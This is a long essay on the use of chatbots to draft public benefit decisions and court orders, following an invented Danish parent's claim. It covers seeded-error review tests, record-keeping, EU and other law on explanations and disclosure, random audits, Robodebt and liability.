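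The office can also ask the chatbot for the strongest argument against its own draft. For Parent A, that would be an argument for granting the claim, and it should mention the 31 missed school days. In the beer pilot, showing people the words on both sides made them less likely to follow wrong answers, but they did worse overall than people who saw only the supporting words. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed a version that showed both sides only when the model's confidence was below its median. In each set of 50 reviews in the main study, the lower-confidence half contained seven of the model's eight mistakes. Before using a chatbot's "medium confidence" in a letter the same way, the office would have to check that the chatbot's stated confidence goes down when it is wrong.

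A chatbot can also comment on the reviewer's work instead of writing the decision. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a study in which scientific reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews; 27% revised them, and blinded evaluators found the revised versions more informative. A chatbot might similarly tell a caseworker that her notes don't mention the possibility of an impairment.

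For high-stakes cases, an office can add a second reader. If each reader catches 60% of faults, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% get past both. In practice, they will often miss the same faults. If half of all faults are easy, with a 90% chance of being caught by each reader, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, each reader still catches 60% on average, but 25% of faults get past both. A second reader may also make the first less careful, because each expects the other to find the problems. Helming and Marsh want one named person to be responsible for the work and another to check it. Giving the readers different jobs should also help. For instance, one could check the letter against the file while the other looks for rulings in which parents won.

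Finally, an office can decide that some cases get no machine draft. Green's test considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the tool is for that task. When discretion matters a lot and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. When the rules are fixed and the tool is reliable, it can do most of the work. In mixed cases, his default is a human decision unless research shows that the tool improves it. Under section 87, calculating the payment from earlier gross pay mostly follows fixed rules, while deciding whether a child's illness is serious depends more on discretion.

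### A seeded-error test

An office can measure whether any of these designs works by deliberately putting known errors, called seeded errors, into drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch. In a hypothetical test where reviewers catch 24 of 40 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%.

Suppose that 50 of the next 1,000 real drafts are faulty. If reviewers catch 60% of them, the office issues about 20 faulty decisions. Across the interval for the catch rate, that number ranges from 13 to 28. This range reflects only the uncertainty about the catch rate and treats the number of faulty drafts as known.

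The office usually won't know how many of the 1,000 drafts are faulty. It could have independent lawyers read a random sample, or it could estimate the number from the faults its reviewers find. If they find 30 faulty drafts and catch 60%, there were probably about 30 / 0.6 = 50. But the uncertain catch rate then affects both the estimated number of faulty drafts and the estimated share that reviewers miss, so the estimate of faulty decisions issued runs from about 11 to 37. The office should also count how many sound drafts its reviewers wrongly change, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 40 planted faults.

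The result depends heavily on which faults the office plants. In an experiment cited in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a submission to a large machine-learning conference. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested LLM reviewers of scientific papers with several kinds of fault, including a number that contradicts a table, a claim stronger than the results support, and a conclusion reversed while the supporting text stays the same. An office could plant similar faults in its letters and count each kind separately.

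| Planted fault (invented figures) | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling that doesn't exist | 10 | 10 |
| Date, name or number that contradicts the file | 12 | 9 |
| Real document misread | 10 | 4 |
| Important fact or ruling left out | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 24 |

If the 50 real faults come in the same proportions, the estimate of 20 faulty decisions holds. But if 5 are invented rulings, 10 contradict the file, 20 misread a document and 15 leave something out, the same reviewers would miss about 28. Obvious faults are the easiest to plant, so a carelessly designed test will make review look better than it is. The best source of realistic faults is the chatbot. The office can run it on closed files, have lawyers find the mistakes, and use those drafts in the test, though this still covers only mistakes that the lawyers noticed.

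Planted faults must never reach an applicant. The safest method is to put them in copies of closed files, with the names changed, and place these in the ordinary queue. A setting in the case system prevents anyone from sending the letters. Someone other than the reviewers keeps a list of the planted drafts and confirms that each one has been removed. The planted drafts must also stay out of the archive that the chatbot searches, or it may repeat their mistakes. If the office tests on live files, a missed fault could lead to an unlawful refusal, and even a fault that is caught could delay a parent's payment.

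Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not which drafts contain the faults. The results measure the office's performance much better than any one reviewer's. If eight reviewers are given five planted faults each, the confidence interval for the detection rate of a reviewer who catches three is about 23% to 88%, too wide to distinguish her from a colleague who catches four.

### Time saved and time spent checking

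Chatbots are usually bought to save time, and better review uses up some of the time saved. Lijo shows that checking limits the gain however good the model becomes. If a letter takes 90 minutes to write without a chatbot, and prompting and checking take 50 minutes even when the draft is perfect, the work can't get more than 1.8 times faster. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. In the GDPval paper, the speedup with GPT-5 is 1.12 to 1.39 times when experts review every output and redo the failures.

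Lijo also offers a simple model of checking. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

With κ at five minutes, a reviewer finds 60% of faults in about 4.6 minutes and 90% in about 11.5. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% would take about seven more minutes per draft, or roughly 115 hours for 1,000 drafts, and would reduce the faulty decisions issued from 20 to 5. These estimates are valid only if a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the fault, which may not happen when the fault is a ruling the draft omits.

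An office can decide whether the remaining faults are worth the time saved by calculating a break-even repair time, which is the time saved per case divided by the increase in the rate of faulty decisions. Suppose the chatbot saves 30 minutes per claim after review, and faulty decisions rise from 10 to 20 per 1,000. The break-even repair time is 30 / 0.01 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, so the tool saves time overall if each additional faulty decision takes less than that to put right.

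That calculation could mislead the municipality, because a wrong refusal that nobody appeals takes it no extra time. At the 2024 maximum of 35,247 kroner a month, a parent wrongly refused compensation for six months loses 211,482 kroner. The municipality has to count such losses, or it will conclude that mistakes matter least when they affect the parents least likely to appeal.

An office also cannot tell from a tool's accuracy alone how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. A municipality choosing between two chatbots should therefore measure how long its caseworkers take when using each one.

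The agency should stop using the chatbot for a type of claim if checking a draft properly takes as long as writing the letter, or if reviewers keep missing serious faults after the agency has changed how they work. Claims that depend on how a child lives with her illness may well be one such type, because the caseworker has to read the whole file to check the draft, and that is most of the work of writing the letter.

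## Recording AI use, giving reasons and allowing a challenge

If the municipality keeps using the chatbot for some claims, someone may later need to find out how it handled Parent A's claim, perhaps her lawyer in June, the appeals board in December or an auditor two years later. By then the caseworker may have changed jobs and the supplier may have withdrawn the model, leaving only the file to consult.

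### What to keep in the file

In this invented example, the caseworker found the faults in the chatbot's draft and assessed Parent A's claim again.

| Item | Entry in the file | What a later reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Product, model version, date and time, web search off | Whether anyone can still run the same system |
| Prompts | Full text, with the office's standing instructions | Whether anybody asked for a refusal |
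| Material supplied | Application, hospital letter of 4 May, ministry's guidance | What the chatbot never received, such as the school's attendance record |
| Output | The unedited draft | What the chatbot proposed |
| Changes | Ruling 999-24 deleted; ground changed from duration to seriousness | Where the signed reasons came from |
| Checks | "Searched the board's collection for 999-24, not found. Read hospital letter in full." | What the caseworker did before signing |
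| Signature | Caseworker and second reader | Whom to ask |

The case system can save the first four items automatically and list the changes by comparing the draft with the signed letter. The caseworker then only has to write what she checked and why she made the important changes. An entry such as "sources checked" is nearly useless because nobody can test it. If she writes that she searched for ruling 999-24, a colleague can repeat the search.

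Helming and Marsh want the record to show what the chatbot contributed, what the user accepted or doubted, and whether she considered other options. If the record doesn't show the prompts, checks and changes, whoever clears the work should send it back. In their worked example, an official marks everything added to the initial notes after opening the chatbot, so that a manager can see where each point came from. They wrote for policy work, where a short note may be enough. A benefits office also needs a record of the exact material supplied, because one missing document can decide a claim.

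The office should add corrections to the record without overwriting anything. Judge Wingate's replacement order in Mississippi carried the same date as the faulty one, so anyone who saw only the replacement could not tell the sequence of events.

Danish authorities must already record important facts and steps in a case. Whether a prompt counts as an important step seems untested, but it would be hard to argue that a draft proposing the result is unimportant.

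### Privacy, deliberation and cost

A full record creates more copies of a child's medical history. The girl's diagnosis may be in the hospital letter, the prompt, the draft and the supplier's logs. The office can limit this by storing the record in the case system, under the same access rules as the file, and by referring to documents instead of copying them. It also has to decide when to delete the record. The sensible minimum is to keep it until Parent A can no longer complain or go to court and any proceedings have ended.

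The prompts also contain information about the caseworker. She is doing her job properly if she asks the chatbot what "long-term" means in section 87, but she may stop asking if her manager reads every question. The office should consult the records to check decisions, not to rank staff.

For judges, the objection is stronger. Many legal systems keep deliberations secret so that judges can try out a view and abandon it. A judge who asks a chatbot for the best argument for the father might later find that prompt quoted as evidence of bias. But Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to disclose relevant documents in their possession to the parties. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, no case law yet clarifies how this applies to AI in court. A chatbot's memo on the facts could count as such a document or as part of the judge's private notes.

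A reasonable compromise would be for the court to keep the whole record, disclose any AI research or text that entered the judgment, and let an appeal court examine the rest if there is a concrete sign of error.

The American judge Richard Posner's test for such procedures is whether they minimise the sum of what wrong decisions cost society and what the procedures cost to run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the written part of the record takes three minutes per letter and a caseworker's hour costs 400 kroner, so the record costs 20 kroner per letter. A parent wrongly refused six months of the maximum payment loses 211,482 kroner, so the record pays for itself if it leads to the correction of one such refusal in about 10,500 letters. If the typical loss is a tenth of that, it has to lead to one correction in about 1,050 letters.

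Metikoš and van Domselaar reject cost-benefit analysis as the basis for procedural rights, because it would let a court or an authority deny explanations in small cases whenever the savings were large enough. They point out that scandals such as the Dutch childcare benefits affair began with cases that looked easy to automate. In Parent A's case the two approaches lead to the same answer, because keeping records is a small burden compared with her loss.

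### What EU law lets a person demand

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an unfavourable decision and to see their file, and it requires the authority to give reasons. Pesch argues that an official who really checks an LLM's draft fulfils the duty to give reasons even if she changes nothing, but an authority that issues the draft without meaningful human involvement does not.

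Parent A can't rely on Article 41 directly, because it binds only the EU's own institutions, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *YS and Others* in 2014. Her municipality decides under the Child's Act, so she has to use the similar rights in the Danish Public Administration Act.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does bind the municipality. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 lets them get a copy of their personal data and, for such decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

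Two rulings clarify how far these rights go. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from a German credit agency. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

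In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", whose main purpose, as Metikoš and van Domselaar note, is to let people contest the decision. The company that ran the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a mathematical formula is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

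### When a person formally decides

Suppose Parent A asks the municipality for the logic behind its refusal, and it replies that a caseworker made the decision. If this is true, the decision was not solely automated, so neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the related part of Article 15 applies. Metikoš and van Domselaar think the GDPR is poorly suited to courts for this reason, since most judicial AI assists judges without replacing them. Parent A most needs an explanation of the chatbot's part if the caseworker signed without reading, but the municipality can cite that signature to deny her one.

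The *SCHUFA* ruling may narrow the gap. If caseworkers sign almost every recommendation without checking it, a court could find that the municipality draws strongly on the chatbot. European data protection authorities also consider that token human involvement doesn't count. But *SCHUFA* concerned a credit score, a single number from a separate company, and it seems unsettled whether the ruling extends to a letter drafted inside the deciding authority.

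Parent A would also need evidence that caseworkers defer to the chatbot. A high agreement rate isn't enough to show this, and the municipality holds the results of any seeded-error test.

She can still ask for a copy of her own and her daughter's data, including the facts in the prompt, but she might not get the chatbot's legal argument. In *YS and Others*, the court held that the legal analysis in an official's memo about a residence permit was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. Danish law on access to files makes a similar distinction. An authority can generally withhold its internal working documents, but not the facts in them that matter to the case.

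### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap, because it also covers systems that assist a human decision-maker. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those listed in Annex III of the act. The list includes systems intended to assess eligibility for essential public benefits or to help judges research and apply the law.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, remain aware of automation bias and disregard its output. Article 26 requires the authority using it to assign oversight to competent, trained people, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. Six months is too short for Parent A if the municipality refuses her claim in May and the appeals board is still considering it in December. Article 86 allows a person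 adversely affected by a decision to ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, changed the timetable in July 2026 but did not amend the Charter or the GDPR.

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. If an authority puts a system into use before the relevant date and its supplier doesn't significantly change the design, the deadline is 2 August 2030. A municipality that starts using a benefits chatbot in 2026 might therefore owe Parent A no notice under Article 26 for almost four years.

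The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to be in force, since the Omnibus did not postpone that part of the act and the amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027. The 2030 deadline for older public systems refers to the whole regulation, so an authority could argue that it delays Article 86 too.

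Even after these dates, an ordinary chatbot may not be covered, because Annex III lists systems by their intended purpose and the supplier of a general chatbot may never have intended it for benefit claims. A municipality that repurposes the chatbot for such claims can take on the supplier's duties, but it isn't obvious that this happens when one caseworker pastes in one file. An authority might also argue that a tool for summaries performs only a preparatory task, which the act can exempt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and took comments until late July.

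The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations now have to take measures to support the development of "AI literacy", rather than to ensure a sufficient level of it.

One disclosure duty, in Article 50, has applied since August 2026. Suppliers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. If Parent A asks a chatbot on the municipality's website about section 87, she should therefore learn that she is talking to a machine. The rule doesn't cover a letter that a caseworker drafts with a chatbot and signs, although the letter matters far more to her.

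### The United States, Colombia, and England and Wales

American law has no equivalent gap for decisions that a person signs, because the Constitution bars the government from depriving someone of property without due process of law, whether or not it used software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get notice and a hearing before a state stops their payments, and that the decision-maker must state the reasons and the evidence relied on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including cost.

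A federal court in Texas applied these principles to an algorithm in 2017. Houston's school district used a private company's secret software to score teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. The court allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Parent A might find the American approach less useful, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people already receiving a benefit. Due process also doesn't give her a general right to know that an official used a chatbot, so she might never learn there was anything to challenge.

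In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled on whether a health insurer could charge for an autistic child's therapies, and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision from ordinary legal sources before consulting the chatbot. The court also set out principles for judges, including transparency, privacy, verification and a rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. It ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

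The Colombian approach depends on the judge reading the law and deciding before consulting a chatbot. A judge who asks the chatbot first and then looks for supporting law could issue an identical ruling, so without timestamps or notes, a reviewing court would have to take the judge's word for the order.

Under the October 2025 version of the guidance for judges in England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and should not enter private information into public chatbots. They do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. If they follow the guidance, they can use AI as a secondary tool without telling the parties.

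The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 warns against delegating decisions to AI, asks users to verify its output independently and suggests that they consider disclosing its use. Because disclosure is only suggested, a litigant can't demand it. Of these three approaches, the Colombian one best protects someone who wants to challenge a ruling, because a higher court can assess how open the judge was about using AI.

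The English approach has the advantage of treating a chatbot like any other research aid, and judges don't list every textbook they open. But the analogy is weak when the judgment includes generated text, because the chatbot's answer may be saved only in the judge's account, where the parties can't read it as they could a textbook.

### Whether to require disclosure

In *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?*, Lobel argues that people's right to know about AI should depend on the purpose of disclosure. Some people want to know as a matter of dignity, or so they can ask for a human instead. Others want to judge how far to trust the result, but disclosure can distort that judgment. Lobel cites an experiment in which doctors received advice on chest X-rays, all of it written by people. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI. In a forecasting study, people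 rated an automated adviser's advice lower when the adviser had replaced a human. A municipality that replaces caseworkers' own letters with AI-written ones might therefore see trust fall even if the new letters are better.

Lower trust is not always a loss, because some of the letters are wrong. The value of disclosure depends on whether the people it prompts to appeal are those who received faulty letters. As an invented example, suppose a municipality sends 1,000 refusals, of which 950 are sound and 50 faulty, and 10% of the recipients in each group appeal.

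| | Extra appeals against sound refusals | Extra appeals against faulty refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label ("prepared with AI"): 14% of each group appeal | 38 | 2 |
| Specific notice: 12% of the sound group and 40% of the faulty group appeal | 19 | 15 |

The bare label produces 19 pointless appeals for every useful one, because it gives parents a reason to be suspicious but no way to tell whether their own letter is wrong. A parent who gets a specific notice can compare its facts with what she knows. No experiment seems to have measured how either the label or the notice affects real appeals, so the size of the difference is a guess.

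A bare label can also become standard wording, and Parent A learns nothing about her own case if every letter contains the sentence "We may use digital tools in processing your case". The authority has to say what the chatbot did in each case, such as summarising the file or drafting the reasons. It can leave out uses that couldn't have affected the decision, such as correcting spelling. Similarly, Helming and Marsh require their checks only if the chatbot might influence matters such as whose interests count, which options the user considers or how she justifies a recommendation.

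### What an explanation must contain to support an appeal

Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several theories of fair procedure to work out what an explanation should contain. If a challenge is meant to correct errors, the explanation has to be faithful, because a litigant who receives the wrong reason will attack the wrong point. If it is meant to respect the litigant as a rational person, a plausible explanation may be enough, since it lets her take part in the argument. On a third view, which they call relational, the procedure should treat her as an equal, so she must be able to understand the explanation without technical training.

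They favour the relational view but also require that the challenge be effective. They therefore conclude that explanations should be specific to the case, faithful and understandable. A friendly but false explanation could act as a "procedural sedative", making people feel fairly treated while the injustice continues.

Faithfulness is the hardest requirement to meet with an LLM. Metikoš and van Domselaar accept that requiring models whose workings people can inspect might rule out LLMs in court. An AI-assisted decision need not require such a model. The municipality can't fully explain why the model wrote its draft, but it can truthfully say what the caseworker gave the chatbot, what the chatbot proposed, what she checked and why she refused the claim. That account is faithful to how the municipality reached its decision, provided that she did the checking and reasoning it describes.

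Critics of explanation rights speak of a "transparency fallacy", because most litigants and their lawyers can't audit an AI system. This is a good reason not to send Parent A technical documents, but she doesn't need to audit the system to notice that a letter leaves out her daughter's bad nights.

### A notice for Parent A

The following notice is fictional. It assumes that the municipality obtained the missing evidence about the girl's daily life and then reassessed the claim. The sentences are numbered to make it easier to match each one with a ground of appeal.

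> (1) We refuse your application of 12 May for compensation for lost earnings under section 87 of the Child's Act. (2) To qualify, your daughter must have either a substantial and permanent impairment or an illness that is serious and also chronic or long-term. (3) We find that her illness is not serious, because it does not have grave consequences in her daily life.
>
> (4) The physiotherapist's report of 28 May shows that she dresses and walks without help. The school's attendance record shows that 24 of the 31 days she missed were for hospital appointments, which have now ended. (5) We sent you both documents on 1 June and received your comments on 8 June. (6) You wrote that she wakes in pain most nights. We accept this, but give more weight to the fact that she manages her school day without extra help. (7) The hospital has found no lasting damage to her joints, so we do not find a substantial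 and permanent impairment. (8) We have not decided whether the illness is chronic or long-term. (9) We would assess the claim differently if she needed daily help to dress or walk, or regularly missed school because of pain.
>
> (10) A chatbot summarised the file and wrote a first draft refusing the claim because the illness would not last long enough. (11) Caseworker Lise Holm rejected that reason, read all the documents and decided the claim on the grounds above. (12) You can ask to see the file, including the chatbot's draft and the record of her checks.
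>
> (13) You can complain by writing to us within four weeks of receiving this letter. If we do not change the decision, we will send your complaint to the appeals board, Ankestyrelsen.

| Sentence | What Parent A can argue |
|---|---|
| 1 | The municipality overlooked another provision under which she could get help. |
| 2 and 3 | It misread the law, for instance by setting the standard for "grave" too high. |
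| 4 | The facts are wrong or incomplete. The physiotherapist may have seen the girl on a good day. |
| 5 | She had no real chance to comment, or the municipality ignored what she wrote. |
| 6 | It gave the bad nights too little weight, since they leave her unfit for work in the morning. |
| 7 | It should have asked the hospital about lasting impairment before deciding. |
| 9 | It applied the wrong test, or her daughter already meets the one it describes. |
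| 10 and 11 | The real reason was still duration, or nobody assessed the claim again. |
| 13 | The board should accept a late complaint because the instructions were wrong. |

Sentence 8 gives her no ground of appeal, but she learns from it that she doesn't have to argue about duration yet, and that she may not get the money even if she wins on seriousness. Sentence 12 helps her test several of the other arguments. The municipality might be entitled to withhold the draft as an internal document, but then she can't check sentences 10 and 11.

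She is most likely to win on sentences 4 and 6, which she can answer with a diary of her daughter's nights or a letter from the girl's teacher. The two sentences about the chatbot are less likely to get her the money by themselves, because the refusal could still be correct. But if the other reasons look as though somebody added them afterwards, she knows from those two sentences to ask for the draft.

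The case system could fill in most of sentence 10 from its record, but it should leave sentence 11 blank for the caseworker to fill in. If the office prints sentence 11 from a template, it will be false in every letter that somebody signed without reading.

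## Auditing many decisions and settling who answers for errors

With a notice like that, Parent A can complain if the refusal is wrong. But an authority that issues thousands of decisions can't count on every parent in her position to complain, so it needs another way to find the errors that nobody challenges.

### What appeals miss

Complaining takes time, confidence and some idea of what went wrong. The Danish appeals board's lawyers reviewed decisions on lost earnings that nobody had appealed, and would have overturned nearly half of them.

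Errors in the applicant's favour are even less likely to be noticed. A parent who gets 20 hours a week when the law allows only 10 has no reason to object, and usually nobody else receives the letter.

In an invented example, a municipality makes 6,000 awards, 300 of them wrong, and 4,000 refusals, 400 of them wrong. If 200 parents appeal and 80 win, the board overturns 40% of the decisions it reviews. The true error rate is 7%, and the appeals correct only 80 of the 700 wrong decisions, all of them refusals. A manager who knows only the 40% can't work out the 7%, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. If she changes the chatbot's instructions after every appeal the municipality loses, she will correct its tendency to be too strict but not its tendency to be too generous.

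### A random audit

In a random audit, independent lawyers decide a sample of cases again. Before anyone opens a file, the office writes down what counts as a serious error. For lost earnings, this might be a wrong grant or refusal, a payment that is off by more than 10%, or reasons that the appeals board would reject. If the auditors defined serious errors afterwards, they could choose a definition that made the result look better or worse.

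Someone outside the team then draws the cases at random from the full list of decisions, including awards. If a file is missing, the auditor records that instead of moving on to the next file, since files may go missing more often in badly handled cases.

Two lawyers separately decide each case on the file as it stood that day, without seeing the letter, the chatbot's draft or the outcome. They must be allowed to answer that the file contains too little information to decide the case. That would have been the right answer for Parent A before the municipality obtained the physiotherapist's report and the attendance record.

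If either lawyer reaches a different result, a third lawyer reads the letter and judges whether the original decision was still defensible, because the law may allow both 10 and 15 hours. This third reading matters because auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly marked 2 of every 100 sound decisions as serious errors, an office that made no errors would appear to have an error rate of 2%. The auditors check the letter's sources and reasons last.

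**No errors in 300 cases.** Suppose the auditors find no serious error in 300 cases. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the office can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In an authority that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a rate of 1% means 1,000 serious errors. To rule out more than 100 a year, it would need about 3,000 cases without a single error.

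If the auditors instead find 5 serious errors in 200 cases, the estimated rate is 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 5.7%. For the same authority, that means about 1,100 to 5,700 serious errors a year. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the problem affects many families.

**Results by group.** As with over-reliance, an overall error rate can hide a group that fares much worse. If only 30 of the 300 error-free cases concern parents who don't speak Danish, the error rate for those parents could be as high as 9.5%. The office can draw extra cases from small groups, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of decisions. Suppose one group receives 90% of decisions and has an error rate of 2%, while another receives 10% and has a rate of 8%. If the office audits equal numbers from each, the plain average is 5%, but the rate across all decisions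 is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%. The office should also report awards and refusals separately. It should do the same for decisions with and without a chatbot draft, or it won't know whether dropping the chatbot would help.

A random sample can miss a fault that affects few cases. If a change to the standard prompt causes errors in 0.5% of decisions, it affects 500 people a year, but a random sample of 300 cases has a 22% chance of including none of them. When auditors do find one, they should search the records for other decisions made with the same prompt.

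### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Finding a fault does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the agency took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no work and properly claim a benefit. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the system would flag an overpayment for the time she was out of work. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

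In 2023, a royal commission described how the scheme had continued despite repeated warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the social security law. From 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Other recipients couldn't cite the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government did not concede until November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. It agreed to refund the roughly A$750 million it had collected from about 381,000 people, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

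The Dutch tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small mistakes, such as failing to show that they had paid a minor part of the costs themselves. A risk-scoring model helped choose which applications staff examined, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of parents, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate them, but it did not follow her advice. Appealing didn't help most parents, because until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

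Robodebt applied a fixed formula, and in the Netherlands officials applied a harsh reading of the statute to people whom a model had helped select. Neither system used a chatbot, so the two cases are not evidence about hallucinated rulings or how caseworkers treat fluent drafts. They do show that an authority can repeat one legal mistake thousands of times, leave each person to disprove it alone, and lose or settle individual cases without changing the rule. An authority that uses one prompt for every claim could do the same. Its mistake might be harder to find, because a chatbot may apply a wrong one-year rule to some files and not others, whereas a lawyer could spot Robodebt's mistake by reading the formula.

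A random audit would have exposed Robodebt only if the auditors had tested the debts against the statute. If they had followed the agency's instructions, they would have averaged the same incomes and found nothing wrong. In the Netherlands, even auditors who followed the highest court would have approved many of the repayment demands.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people need an impartial second look at decisions, with remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. Carney's rulings corrected the outcome but not the rule. An authority can reduce the risk of leaving a faulty rule in place by deciding in advance what will make it stop using a chatbot. It might suspend the chatbot for a type of claim once the whole confidence interval for the rate of serious errors lies above 1%. Five serious errors in 200 cases would be just enough to trigger the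 suspension, but with four the interval would start at 0.8%. Someone outside the department that bought the chatbot should have the power to enforce the suspension.

The authority also has to reopen the decisions the fault affected. It can pay the difference to people it underpaid, but asking overpaid people to return money years later could repeat part of what went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands. Many legal systems also protect people who spent overpayments in good faith.

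### Who answers for a wrong decision

Parent A mainly needs the municipality to correct the decision and pay her. Other sanctions may make future errors less likely but often don't help her.

| Who | What can follow | What Parent A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Official who signed | Retraining or discipline | Usually nothing directly |
| Authority | Reversal, back payment, sometimes damages, an end to its use of the tool | Her money, if the refusal was wrong |
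| Lawyer who filed false material | Fine, costs order, professional discipline, a claim by the client | Sometimes her legal costs |
| Judge | Reversal, reassignment of the case, a misconduct complaint | A new ruling |
| Supplier | Contract claim, refund, loss of the contract | Usually nothing directly |

The authority should answer for the error first, because it made the decision and is the only one that can correct it. It can't send Parent A to the software company. Disciplining the caseworker is fair if she had time to open the hospital letter and didn't. If her manager gave her 14 minutes per file, the manager is more to blame, and punishing the caseworker wouldn't give the next one any more time.

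Suppliers are harder to hold responsible because their standard terms often limit liability and tell users to verify the output. An authority therefore has to negotiate in advance for access to logs, notice of model changes and a right to end the contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, won't help Parent A much either, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not a lost benefit.

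Courts treat lawyers and judges very differently. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief can fine the lawyer, order them to pay the other side's costs, or refer the matter to their professional body, even if the invented case deceived nobody. The client may also be able to sue the lawyer.

A party who finds an invented case in a judge's order can appeal or ask the judge to correct it. The appeals court can overturn the order and, in rare cases such as the Mississippi one, send the case to another judge. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, so the party can't recover its losses from the judge. Other judges can discipline a federal judge for misconduct, but only Congress can remove one.

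There is a good reason for this difference, since judges might favour whichever side was likelier to sue if losing parties could sue them. But it means that when a lawyer drafts an order with a chatbot and the judge signs it unchecked, an appeals court can usually fine only the lawyer, although both failed to look up the cases. Because judges face weaker sanctions, courts depend more on checks before signing, such as a review by a second clerk.

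### When an official chatbot misinforms people

Citizens can also lose money or rights by following an official chatbot's advice before any authority has made a decision. The best-known ruling on chatbot advice, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from private law. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later told him this was not allowed. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the damages as C$650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares.

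We can learn less about AI from the ruling than its fame suggests. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that it isn't clear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI. The result didn't depend on whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. The duty of care also arose from a commercial relationship, which Parent A doesn't have with her municipality.

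Public law is often less generous to people who rely on wrong advice. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder, followed a navy office's outdated advice about how much he could earn without losing his disability benefit. He earned too much and lost six months of payments. In 1990 the US Supreme Court refused to make the government pay him, because a mistaken official can't authorise spending that Congress hasn't authorised.

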